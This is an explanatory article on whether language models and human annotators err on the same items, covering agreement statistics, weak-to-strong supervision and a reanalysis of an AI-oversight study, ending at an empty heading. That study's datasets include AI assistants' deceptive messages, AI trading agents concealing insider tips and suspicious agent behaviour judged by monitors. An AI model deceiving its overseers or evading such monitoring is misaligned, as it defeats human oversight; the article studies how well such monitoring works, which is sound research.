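# Do language models and human annotators make mistakes on the same items?

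## What does it mean for a model and a person to make the same mistake?

Language models now do much of the labeling that people used to do, such as sorting texts into categories, checking claims against sources and judging which of two replies is better. An annotator is whoever assigns a label to an item, whether a crowdworker (a member of the public who does small paid tasks through an online platform), an expert, or a language model, called a model labeler in that role. All annotators make mistakes, and error overlap is the general term for how much two annotators' mistakes fall on the same items. Error overlap matters to researchers who use a model to label their data, and to AI safety researchers who use a small model to stand in for a human supervisor.

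"While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" is what linguists call a garden-path sentence, because its opening leads readers into a wrong parse that they have to undo when they reach "barked". The correct answer to the question "Did the boy wash the dog?" is no, because the boy washed himself. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested native English speakers and a large set of language models on questions like this one. The people saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and then had five seconds to answer. They got 95.4% of the simple comprehension questions right, but only 37.0% of the questions aimed at the misreading. The models received the whole sentence at once, yet even the best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged only 78%. When the researchers gave the sentence about the dog to the image generator Dall-e-3, it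 drew a boy washing a dog.

Suppose a crowdworker and a model both answer yes to a question whose correct answer is no. The weakest claim we can make is that they share an error, meaning that both got the same item wrong. To establish this, we need only a record of whether each answer was correct.

A stronger claim is that the model and the person gave the same wrong answer. This is always true when both get a yes-or-no question wrong, but other questions can have more than one wrong answer. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) also uses sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by "Who did the student like?" The answer is the teacher. If a person said "the man" and a model produced "the student", both would be wrong, but their answers would differ.

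The strongest claim is that the model and the person failed for the same reason, and no single item can establish it. In the garden-path experiment, the researchers partly tested this claim by varying the sentences to separate three possible causes: the order of the clauses, the plausibility of the noun as an object (men hunt deer more often than they hunt children), and whether the verb seems to require an object. All three affected the human readers, and many models' accuracy moved in the same directions. This is better evidence of a common cause than a matching "yes". However, a person who sees the words flash past may fail because the first parse lingers in memory, and it is not obvious why a model with the full text available should have that problem. In the later study, Amouyal and colleagues state that a structure can be hard for both people and models without both struggling in the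 same way.

In *Beyond accuracy*, a comparison of human vision with image-recognition networks, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue that making errors on the same items is a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to share a strategy. Different strategies can produce identical results, as Quicksort and Mergesort do when they sort the same list.

### The joint outcome table

An answer counts as wrong when it differs from the reference label, which is the label researchers treat as correct when they score annotators. The reference label usually comes from experts, an answer key or a vote among several people, and it can itself be wrong. Once a person and a model have labeled the same items and been scored, each item falls into one of four groups: both right, only the person right, only the model right, or neither right. The counts of these groups form the joint outcome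 table.

Accuracy alone does not determine these counts. If a crowdworker and a model each label 100 items and each get 80 right, their counts could match either row below or fall anywhere in between.

| | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Entirely separate errors | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose a model and a person each label 80 of 100 items correctly. Their accuracies alone don't show whether they made the same mistakes. If they gave the same wrong answers on the same 20 items, their labels match everywhere, and comparing them won't reveal any of the mistakes. If they were wrong on entirely different items, every mistake shows up as a disagreement, and a perfect referee could get all 100 items right by choosing between the two answers.

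Real tables lie between the extremes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares human judgements with those of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on 3,957 items of the kind that come up in the oversight of AI systems, such as whether an assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The human answer to each item was the most common answer among a committee of three crowdworkers. The committees were right on 62.5% of items and the model on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, and only the model on 15.5%. By subtraction, both were right on 49.8% and neither on 22.0%. The committees were therefore right on a little over a third of the items the model got wrong, and wrong on the rest. Two annotators with these accuracies would share some errors by chance, so the 22.0% does not by itself show any special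 similarity between the model and the committees.

Two features of the study limit how far these numbers generalize. First, Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which both people and models make plenty of mistakes, and excluded those on which a screening model scored 70% or more. On easy labeling work, nearly every item would fall in the "both right" group. Second, the human answers in the table come from a vote among three people, which removes some individual slips, so a table for one crowdworker would differ.

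The table also doesn't record which wrong label each annotator gave. In CulturalBench, one of the eight datasets, each question requires four true-or-false judgements, so there are fifteen ways to get it wrong. Two annotators in the "neither right" group may therefore have given different wrong answers.

Error rates alone don't show whether a model and people make mistakes on the same items. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many of a model's errors come from ambiguity in the task and how many from the model's own shortcomings. New human annotators label the items too, and the paper attributes to the task a share of the model's errors equal to h / (h + m), where h is the human error rate and m is the model's. (It does this separately for near misses and for larger errors on an ordered scale.) In the invented example,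 if all errors are of one type, both rates are 20%, so the formula attributes half of the model's 20 errors to the task. The result is the same for both rows of the table, although in one row people got every item wrong that the model did, and in the other they got none of those items wrong. The paper states its assumption that ambiguity tends to produce errors in people and models alike. This is reasonable, but it concerns the joint outcome table, and two error rates are not enough to test it.

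### Replacements and stand-ins

Whether overlapping mistakes are welcome depends on what the model labeler is for. Most researchers who use one want to replace human annotators at lower cost and with no more errors, preferably fewer. A typical case is *Auto-Features* (2026), a labeled collection of records about car equipment. Google's gemini-3.6-flash agreed with a human annotator at least as well as two humans agreed with each other. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, the human-model pairs scored 0.682 and the human pairs 0.641. The comparison between humans covered only 108 tasks, against 1,301 for the comparison with the model, so the researchers claimed only that the model is as reliable as one additional human annotator.

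Others want a stand-in, a model that represents a human supervisor in an experiment. A stand-in should make the same errors that people make. If it is much more accurate than the people it represents, or equally accurate but wrong on different items, the experiment does not show how those people would supervise.

The same finding can therefore support using a model for one purpose and count against using it for another. For the fact-checking dataset *M4FC* (2025), GPT-4o extracted labels from published fact-checks, and crowdworkers then reviewed them. In some cases the crowdworkers flagged correct labels as wrong. They had all passed demanding attention tests, so the researchers attributed the errors to the difficulty of the task and concluded that GPT-4o seemed to understand it better than the crowdworkers did. This result supports replacing the crowdworkers with GPT-4o but counts against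 using it to simulate them, since it was right on the items they got wrong. Conversely, a model that reproduced every human error would be ideal for simulating annotators, but replacing them with it would only save money, not improve the labels.

A model is also unlikely to reproduce some human errors. Xu and colleagues list decision fatigue, lapses of attention and limits of memory among the sources of random error in human labeling, whereas for models they point to inadequate tuning and technical instability. When a reviewer becomes careless late in the day, which items they get wrong depends on the order in which they see them. A model that labels each item separately does not tire, and the order of the items does not affect its errors. It could therefore have the same error rate as the reviewer but be wrong about different items.

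### The weak-to-strong experiment

The best-known use of a stand-in is OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers were concerned about a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves and can no longer judge the systems' work reliably. No one can yet run that experiment directly, so they replaced the weak human with a weak model. In most of their experiments, they first trained a small model on reference labels and had it label a fresh set of items, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much more capable model on those labels. They also trained the same capable model on reference labels instead, to see how well it could do with good supervision. They measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and this ceiling the capable model closed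 when trained on the small model's labels. If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the capable model trained on weak labels reaches 70%, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2.

The analogy assumes that the small model's mistakes resemble a human supervisor's in whatever respects affect what the capable model learns. A similar number of mistakes would not be enough. If the wrong labels follow a pattern that is easy to learn, the capable model may learn that pattern along with the task, whereas scattered errors give it less to imitate. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of today's weak models may differ in kind from those people will make when they supervise superhuman systems.

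All three senses of "the same mistake" bear on this assumption. On the language tasks, which the researchers converted to a choice between two labels, a stand-in that failed on the same items as a person would necessarily give the same wrong labels. On the chess puzzles it could fail on the same items with different wrong moves, because most positions offer many bad moves. The reason for an error matters because it determines which other items a supervisor will get wrong. A supervisor who errs because a text is long will err on other long texts, and one who errs because a subject is unfamiliar will err on other texts about that subject. These two supervisors might err on the same items in one dataset and on different items in another.

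### Errors and disagreements

An answer can be a mistake only if the question has a correct answer. The item about the boy and the dog has one, but a similar item is less clear. Amouyal and colleagues also used the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked whether the man hunted the deer. The accurate answer, as they say, is "Not necessarily", because the sentence neither states that he did nor rules it out. They followed earlier experiments in counting "no" as right and "yes" as wrong. This convention is defensible, but it is the only reason that a person and a model who both answer "yes" make the same mistake here.

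Mistakes are even harder to define when the label records a preference. In one of the datasets that Shi and colleagues used, annotators pick the better of two replies to a user, and the reference label is that user's own choice. One user had asked about studies of the bad effects of music. Both replies made the same four points, but reply A closed with a question about a movie the user had watched, while reply B had a generic introduction and ending. The user preferred A, as did all three crowdworkers who judged the pair without AI assistance. Sonnet and Google's Gemini chose B. In the joint outcome table, this is an item that only the people got right. But the annotators did not see the earlier conversation, in which the movie may well have come up, and without it a question about a movie looks like a flaw. It is therefore hard to say that the models made a mistake, though we can observe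 that they disagreed with the user.

Social scientists often label texts using a codebook, a set of written rules. Two careful readers can apply the same rule to the same text and reach different valid labels, so for many of these tasks researchers can observe only disagreement, not error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models, trained human coders and crowdworkers on such tasks and finds that agreement between models and human coders closely tracks agreement among the humans themselves. Models therefore disagree with people more on the kinds of task where people disagree more with each other. This doesn't establish that they make the same errors, because when a model and a coder agree on a difficult text, they may both be right or both be wrong.

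Researchers can also miss shared mistakes when they treat one group of human annotators as the standard and count every disagreement with it as a model error. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined such disagreements in a set of arguments about the minimum wage, 31 for GPT-4o and 35 for OpenAI's o3-mini, with 20 records common to both. In a few cases, the annotators and the models were both wrong, and a third label was correct. These shared errors were found only because the wrong labels differed. If a model had given the same wrong label as the annotators, the comparison would have counted the item as correct, and no one would have had a reason to re-examine it.

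## How is error overlap measured, and how much would chance produce?

Suppose a person and a model label the same 1,000 items, each with two possible labels, such as "deceptive" and "not deceptive". The person gets 200 wrong, the model gets 150 wrong, and they are both wrong on 90 items. That leaves 110 items that only the person gets wrong, 60 that only the model gets wrong, and 740 that both get right.

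| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

If the model's and the person's errors were independent, the person would be wrong on about 20% of the 150 items the model got wrong, just as on any other items, so they would share about 30 errors by chance. With these totals, the number of shared errors would fall between about 21 and 39 in 95% of cases. The 90 they actually share is three times the expected number and well outside that range.

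An excess of 60 shared errors is hard to compare across studies with different numbers of items and different accuracies, so researchers usually reduce the table to a single coefficient. Several coefficients are in use, and they can give very different values for the same table.

### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with human observers. It ignores which label each annotator gave and uses only whether the label was right. An item counts as consistent if both annotators got it right or both got it wrong. In the example, that is 740 + 90 = 830 items, or 0.83 of the total. Independent annotators with the same accuracies would be consistent on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71 of the items. Cohen's kappa rescales the difference so that 0 means chance and 1 means that the outcomes always match:

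kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.83 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.41

Most of the consistent items here are ones that both annotators got right, despite the name "error consistency". Geirhos and colleagues concede that the term may sound imprecise. They chose it because people and networks are often highly accurate, which makes their few errors the most informative trials.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give kappa a concrete interpretation in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. In it, the model copies the person's outcome, right or wrong, on some fraction of the items and errs independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the copied fraction. Otherwise, kappa needs an adjustment. In the example, where kappa is 0.41, a copied fraction of 0.375 reproduces the table. The 375 copied items contain 75 errors, all shared. On the other 625,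 the model errs 12% of the time, which adds 75 errors, 15 of which the person happens to share. The model therefore makes 150 errors in total, and the person shares 90 of them. If the person copies the model instead, the fraction is 0.47, so the interpretation depends on which annotator we take as the reference.

### Phi and Yule's Q

Phi is the correlation coefficient, calculated with each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. Yule's Q is an older measure of association for two-by-two tables. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) describes both as ways to measure how much two classifiers' errors overlap, which matters when combining classifiers by vote. In the example, phi is about 0.42 and Q is about 0.82.

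Kappa and phi are close because both divide the same excess of shared errors, 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06 of all items, by nearly the same number. If their errors were independent, only the person would be wrong on 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 of the items, and only the model on 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. Kappa divides the excess by the arithmetic mean of these two values, 0.145, and phi divides it by their geometric mean, about 0.143. The two coefficients are equal when the person and the model have the same error rate, and otherwise kappa is slightly nearer to zero.

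Q compares the odds of a human error on the items the model got wrong with the odds on the items it got right. The person was wrong on 90 and right on 60 of the first group, and wrong on 110 and right on 740 of the second. The odds of a human error are therefore about 10.1 times as high where the model also failed, and Q = (10.1 − 1) / (10.1 + 1) ≈ 0.82.

Q differs most from kappa and phi when one annotator's errors all fall within the other's. If all 150 of the model's errors were among the person's 200, Q would be exactly 1, even though the person would have made 50 errors that the model did not. Kappa would be 0.83 and phi 0.84. As Kuncheva and Whitaker note, phi is never further from zero than Q. A Q of 0.82 in one paper and a kappa of 0.41 in another may reflect the same amount of overlap.

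### The limits that accuracy sets

The person and the model can share at most 150 errors, because the model made only 150. Geirhos and colleagues give the general rule that the highest possible share of consistent items is 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. Here that is 0.95, so kappa can't exceed (0.95 − 0.71) / 0.29 ≈ 0.83. If the two shared no errors, kappa would be about −0.21, not −1. The observed 90 shared errors are halfway between the 30 expected by chance and the maximum of 150, so the observed kappa of 0.41 is half its maximum.

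When accuracies are far apart, this limit can determine the result. In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted the shape as correct. Their ten observers averaged about 78%, and ResNet-50, a standard network, got 18%. Kappa averaged 0.068 between people and the network, against 0.331 between people. The researchers took such results as a sign that networks and people very likely use different strategies. But kappa can't exceed about 0.12 at those accuracies, so 0.068 is more than half the maximum. The network mostly classified images by texture, so its poor accuracy is already good evidence of a different strategy, and the low kappa adds little to it.

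Klein and colleagues make the same objection to later comparisons of this kind. They add that kappa is 0 if only one annotator makes errors, and undefined if neither does. They advise choosing items on which accuracy is around 75%, and not above 90%. Much ordinary labeling is easier than that, so error consistency on it will be unstable unless the dataset is large.

All three coefficients stay the same if the person and the model trade places, but the practical questions usually depend on which is which. The person also gets wrong 60% of the items the model gets wrong (90 of 150), while the model gets wrong 45% of the items the person gets wrong (90 of 200). By chance the figures would be 20% and 15%. A researcher who hires the person to catch the model's mistakes needs the 60%, because the person would make a mistake on those items too. If the model will replace the person, the 45% matters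 more, because the model reproduces fewer than half of the person's errors and adds 60 that the person did not make.

Some studies avoid choosing a direction by dividing the number of shared errors by the number of items that at least one annotator got wrong. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses this measure, the error Jaccard, for pairs of models. In the example, the error Jaccard is 90 / 260, or 35%. It does not correct for chance, and independent errors would give about 9% here.

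### Item difficulty and the human-human baseline

Errors can easily overlap more than independence predicts, because some items are harder than others for nearly everyone. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items are hard and 800 are easy. On the hard items, the person errs 80% of the time and the model 55%. On the easy ones, each errs 5% of the time. Within each group, their errors are independent. The person then makes 160 + 40 = 200 errors and the model 110 + 40 = 150. They share 88 errors on the hard items and 2 on the easy ones, for a total of 90. These totals match the table we started with, so a kappa of 0.41 may reflect only that both annotators find the same items hard.

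Models can err on the same items far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares 32 models with human reference labels on three datasets about inference between sentences. All 32 disagreed with the reference label on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item in each. The paper notes that differences in item difficulty can also cause this clustering, so the clustering doesn't identify any particular fault that the models share.

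The connection between kappa and difficulty is in fact exact. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared vision models with a panel of human observers. Let m be 1 if the model got an item right and 0 if it didn't, and let p be the fraction of people who got it right. The fraction of people whose outcome matches the model's is then mp + (1 − m)(1 − p). If we average this over all items and subtract the agreement expected by chance, what remains is twice the covariance of m and p. Therefore:

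kappa = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected)

With a single person, p is always 0 or 1. In the example, the average of mp is 0.74, because the model and the person were both right on 740 items, and the product of their accuracies is 0.68. The covariance is the difference, 0.06, and 2 × 0.06 / 0.29 again gives 0.41. Error consistency is therefore a rescaled measure of whether the model tends to be right on the items that more people get right.

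People also share difficulties, so the overlap between two people on the same items is a better comparison than chance. Athreya and Malladi measured this human-human baseline with data that Geirhos and colleagues had also analyzed, from an experiment in which ten observers each sorted 80 silhouettes into 16 categories. Across the 45 pairs of observers, kappa averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A kappa of 0.45 between a model and a person would therefore fall within the human range.

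Part of that range is noise, since a kappa near 0.5 from 80 images can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. But part of it probably reflects real differences between people, whose accuracy ranged from 59% to 84%. If the baseline comes from only one pair of annotators, how humanlike a model looks could therefore depend heavily on which pair was chosen.

Of the 45 models that Athreya and Malladi tested, four matched or exceeded the average human pair's kappa of 0.489 while also being more accurate than the people. The highest values were between 0.54 and 0.59, below the 0.616 that the most typical observer scored when compared with the other nine. The human baseline varies with the material. Human pairs averaged 0.331 on the images with conflicting shapes and textures, so a kappa of 0.41 would be above the baseline in that experiment and below it in the other.

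Researchers can estimate how uncertain a kappa is by bootstrapping. They sample items from the dataset with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, recalculate kappa, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. For the 1,000-item example, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.34 to 0.49. With 100 items in the same proportions, it would be about 0.18 to 0.64, which is too wide to show whether a model falls well short of a typical human pair or exceeds it. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per annotator. They reanalyzed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people and confirmed that people were more consistent with each other than the models were with people. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking, so many of the reported differences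 between models may be noise.

### The rate of identical wrong answers

For items with more than two options, researchers need a separate measure of how often two annotators who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They usually divide the number of items on which both gave the same wrong label by the number of items that both got wrong.

If each of the 1,000 items had four options, three of them wrong, two annotators who picked among the wrong options at random would match on one third of their shared errors, or 30 of the 90. With ten options, they would match on one ninth. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this rate for pairs of models on two public collections of multiple-choice results. On the collection with four-option questions, the average pair gave the same wrong answer on 60% of its shared errors. On the other, where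 most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, against a chance level of 12.7%. The 42.3% is further above chance, at more than three times the chance level, while the 60% is less than twice its chance level.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) applies Cohen's kappa to the wrong labels in shared errors only and calls the result misclassification agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses it alongside error consistency, which treats all shared errors alike. If the two annotators in the example gave the same wrong label on 54 of their 90 shared errors and chance would produce 30 such matches, misclassification agreement would be (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40. The CAPA similarity measure instead combines right and wrong answers in one score and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

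Chance agreement is one third only if all three wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true. If 70% of those who err choose one option, 20% another and 10% the last, two independent annotators who both err will choose the same wrong option 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. An observed rate of 60% would then be barely above chance.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for one source of unequal choices, the tendency of models to favor certain option positions. For each pair of GPT-4.1 and a Claude model, the study shuffles each model's wrong answers across items, preserving how often it picks each wrong option, then counts how often the answers match. This gives a chance level for models that, say, choose D too often. It doesn't account for tempting wrong options whose position varies by question, so matches above this level may still come from options that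 would fool many independent annotators. The comparison also covered only 46 questions, and one pair had only 12 shared errors, too few for a statistically significant result.

### Agreement on labels

Most papers that report Cohen's kappa for a model and a person calculate it from the labels, not from whether the labels were right. *Auto-Features* reports a kappa of this kind, 0.682, for human-model pairs. It measures how often two annotators give the same label, beyond the agreement expected by chance from how often each annotator uses each label. It can be calculated without reference labels, and it can be high even when the annotators share no errors.

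Suppose that half of the 1,000 items are "yes" and half are "no", and that each annotator's errors are evenly divided between the two. Each annotator then answers "yes" half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.50. With 90 shared errors, the labels match on 830 items, and the label kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.66, while error consistency is 0.41. If the annotators shared only the 30 errors expected by chance, the labels would match on 710 items. Error consistency would be 0, but the label kappa would still be 0.42, because both annotators are usually right and therefore usually give the same label.

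The discrepancy grows with accuracy. Two annotators who are each right on 95% of such items and never wrong on the same one have a label kappa of 0.80, which many researchers would take as a sign that the two are interchangeable. A label kappa can support a claim that a model labels about as consistently as another person would, but it can't show that the model makes that person's mistakes.

### One person or a committee

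Shi and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.6 with committees of three crowdworkers. The committees were wrong on 37.5% of items and the model on 34.7%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13.0% of items. Both were actually wrong on 22.0%, which gives a kappa of about 0.39. This kappa isn't comparable to one between two individual people, because a committee's answer doesn't behave like one person's.

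The accuracy of a majority vote depends on where its members' errors fall. Kuncheva and Whitaker consider seven classifiers that are each right on 60 of 100 items. If all seven are right on the same 60, the vote is also right on 60. If their errors are independent, the vote is right on about 71. If their errors are spread as evenly as possible, at least four of the seven are right on every item, so the vote is right on all 100. The vote therefore leaves very different sets of errors to compare with a model's, even though the individual accuracies are the same.

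Suppose three people label the same 200 hard and 800 easy items, each with the error rates of the person in the example (80% on hard items and 5% on easy ones), and err independently within each group. Their majority answer is wrong on about 179 hard items but only 6 easy ones, because voting removes errors that only one of them makes and keeps those that most of them make. The model's kappa therefore rises from 0.41 against one person to 0.51 against the majority answer, even though the model hasn't changed.

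| | Compared with one person | Compared with a committee of three |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Another person | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The model falls well short of another person in both columns. But a researcher who scored the model against a committee (0.51) and took the baseline from pairs of individuals (0.56) would conclude that the model was almost as close to people as they are to each other. The baseline has to come from comparing a person with a committee of other people. A committee doesn't always raise kappa. If people erred on fewer than half of the hard items, voting would remove many of those errors too.

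Averaging over people is safer than voting because it keeps the minority's errors in the calculation. Athreya and Malladi scored each model against the fraction of the ten observers who got an image right. The result never differed by more than 0.013 from the average of ten separate comparisons with individuals. When they compared each observer with the other nine in this way, the mean kappa was 0.487, almost the same as the 0.489 for pairs of observers.

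*LAION-C* (2025), a test set of distorted images for vision models, compares models with another kind of human reference, a single list with one response per image. Each participant saw different images, so the researchers combined everyone's responses to make the list. It keeps individual mistakes, as one person's answers would, but it mixes people of different ability. Because no two people judged the same image, the list can't provide a human-human baseline.

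## Where the right answer is known, do models fail on the items that people fail?

On most tasks with a known answer, people and models fail on the same items more often than they would by chance. The largest study, by Shi and colleagues on the oversight of AI systems, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers. For each item, three people answered alone, three others chose among answers that a model suggested, and three more worked through subtasks that a model had prepared. The answers from people who worked alone are the best measure of the overlap, because help from a model changes which items people get wrong.

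### Shared errors on oversight tasks

These counts are calculated from the rounded percentages published for unaided committees and Sonnet 4.6, so they may be off by a few items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 1,971 | 503 |
| Committee wrong | 613 | 870 |

The committees were wrong on 63% of the items Sonnet got wrong, but on only 24% of the items it got right, which is why error consistency (kappa) is as high as 0.39. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is nearly the same. It and the same committees were both wrong on 23.4% of items, and kappa is about 0.41.

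The two models' mistakes correlate more strongly with each other than with the mistakes of the three-crowdworker committees. On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, phi was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between a model and the committees. On seven of the eight datasets, the committees correctly answered more of the items Sonnet got wrong than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

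This difference doesn't necessarily mean that people understand the items differently. People who hurry, guess or misread make errors that other annotators don't share, and such errors lower phi whatever the people know. This seems to have happened to some extent, because Sonnet's phi falls to about 0.33 (also arithmetic) against single raters instead of committees, as we would expect if voting removes such errors. The study has no human-human baseline, so we can't tell whether two committees of crowdworkers would match each other as closely as the two models do.

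### Overlap within each dataset

Part of the pooled correlation could come from mixing easy and hard datasets. The committees and Sonnet were each right on about 80% of FACTS, a set of factual questions that call for a web search. On BBEH-Safety, a set of reasoning puzzles, the committees were right on 40% and Sonnet on 49%. Pooling the two datasets would produce a correlation even if the committees' errors and Sonnet's were independent within each dataset.

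The appendix gives enough figures to calculate the overlap for each dataset separately. The last three columns below are arithmetic.

| Dataset and task | Test items | Committee right | Sonnet right | Neither right | Neither, by chance | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench: should a household robot do this task? | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0.56 |
| CulturalBench: which statements about a culture are true? | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 16.3% | 7.9% | 0.42 |
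| Liar's Bench: is an assistant's message deceptive? | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 38.5% | 28.4% | 0.41 |
| BBEH-Safety: reasoning puzzles | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 0.37 |
| FACTS: factual questions | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 0.33 |
| Attune: which reply did the user prefer? | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 29.6% | 25.1% | 0.18 |
| SHADE-Arena: is an AI agent's behavior suspicious? | 106 | 61.0% | 68.9% | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.13 |
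| Diff-Aware: questions about bias and fairness | 58 | 37.9% | 84.5% | 8.6% | 9.6% | −0.06 |

(The committee figure for SHADE-Arena covers 105 of the 106 items.)

Removing the differences between datasets lowers the overall phi from 0.41 to about 0.37. If models and people made errors independently, we would expect both to be wrong on 11.7% of the test items based on their overall accuracies, or 13.4% based on their accuracies on each of the eight datasets. Both are actually wrong on 20.9%, so pooling the datasets explains less than a fifth of the excess over 11.7%.

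The average phi of 0.37 combines very different values. SafeAgentBench is at 0.56 and Attune at 0.18, and both datasets are large enough for the difference to be real. The two smallest datasets are less informative because, with 58 items, phi can easily be off by 0.25 in either direction. On Diff-Aware, phi could not have exceeded about 0.33, given the gap between the two accuracies. The 0.13 for SHADE-Arena is compatible with no overlap.

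Even on household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, where phi is high, Sonnet accepted more unsafe tasks than the committees did and refused fewer safe ones. Sonnet accepted 48 unsafe tasks that the committees correctly refused, while the committees accepted only two that Sonnet correctly refused. The committees refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, and Sonnet refused one that the committees correctly accepted.

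Liar's Bench includes reports from AI trading agents that have received insider tips. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that the committees judged correctly, and the committees wrongly flagged two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet caught every deceptive report that the committees caught, plus four that they missed. In both datasets, much of the disagreement seems to come from how readily each annotator answers "unsafe" or "deceptive", more than from what each can recognize.

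CulturalBench has a similar pattern. Its answer key nearly always marks exactly one of four statements as true. When Sonnet marked several as true, the committees were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements in which one side was right. When Sonnet marked only one as true, Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 such disagreements.

### Research pitches, where errors were almost independent

Journal editors and editorial board members, by contrast, made errors almost unrelated to those of the models they were compared with. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 of them to sort short pitches for management papers into four quality tiers. The reference label was the tier of the journal that had published the paper. The pitches described the research question and the theory but left out the methods, results, authors and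 journal. Each pitch received about three ratings, and the most common one counted as the experts' answer. Ties eliminated 31 of the 120 pitches, leaving 89.

The model answer averages the probabilities from two fine-tuned models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both the models and the experts were right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 19 pitches, so kappa is only about 0.03. With 89 pitches, its 95% interval is roughly −0.17 to 0.24, which is consistent with a modest overlap in errors but not with the kappa of about 0.37 found on the oversight tasks.

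The experts were wrong on 20 of the 33 pitches the models got wrong (61%), compared with 58% of all 89 pitches, so the models' errors barely predicted the experts' errors. Gong and colleagues describe the two sets of errors as largely disjoint, which overstates the separation.

Fine-tuning may account for much of this. The researchers trained each model on 4,479 other pitches labeled by journal tier, so the models learned from what journals had published, not from editors' opinions of the pitches. Before training, the two models were right on 25.0% and 22.5% of the test pitches, about what guessing would achieve. Afterwards they were right on 57.5% and 58.3%. The editors may not rely on the same cues that the models learned from publication records.

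Both the human panels and the untuned models concentrated their answers in the two middle tiers, while the fine-tuned models used all four more evenly. A preference for the middle tiers can by itself make errors overlap. Suppose two annotators who know nothing about the pitches choose at random between the middle tiers, on a test with equal numbers from all four. Each is right 25% of the time. Both are wrong on every top-tier and bottom-tier item and on a quarter of the rest. They are therefore both wrong on 62.5% of items, compared with 56.3% if their errors were independent, which gives a phi of 0.33.

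If fine-tuning is responsible, the trained models' errors should also be unrelated to those of untuned models, and they are. Gong and colleagues compared the fine-tuned pair with the most common answer of 11 leading general-purpose models, using McNemar's test, which depends only on the items that exactly one side got right. We can work out how often the two sides were right or wrong together from the test statistic and the two accuracies. Of 114 pitches, both sides were right on 28, only the fine-tuned pair on 42, only the general-purpose models on 16, and neither on 28. Kappa is about 0.03, as it was between the fine-tuned models and the editors.

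Another likely cause is that the editors disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.047 among them, so they agreed on a pitch's tier barely more often than chance. They agreed better on which pitches were stronger. A vote among three such raters is partly random, so no other annotator's errors can match its errors closely.

A panel of 174 junior researchers offers a partial check. It supplied about 21 ratings per pitch, so a vote can average out more of the noise. The same reconstruction gives a kappa of about 0.15 between this panel and the fine-tuned models on 103 pitches. This is the direction we would expect if noise had hidden some overlap, but the sample is too small to distinguish 0.15 from zero.

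### Diagnoses that models omit

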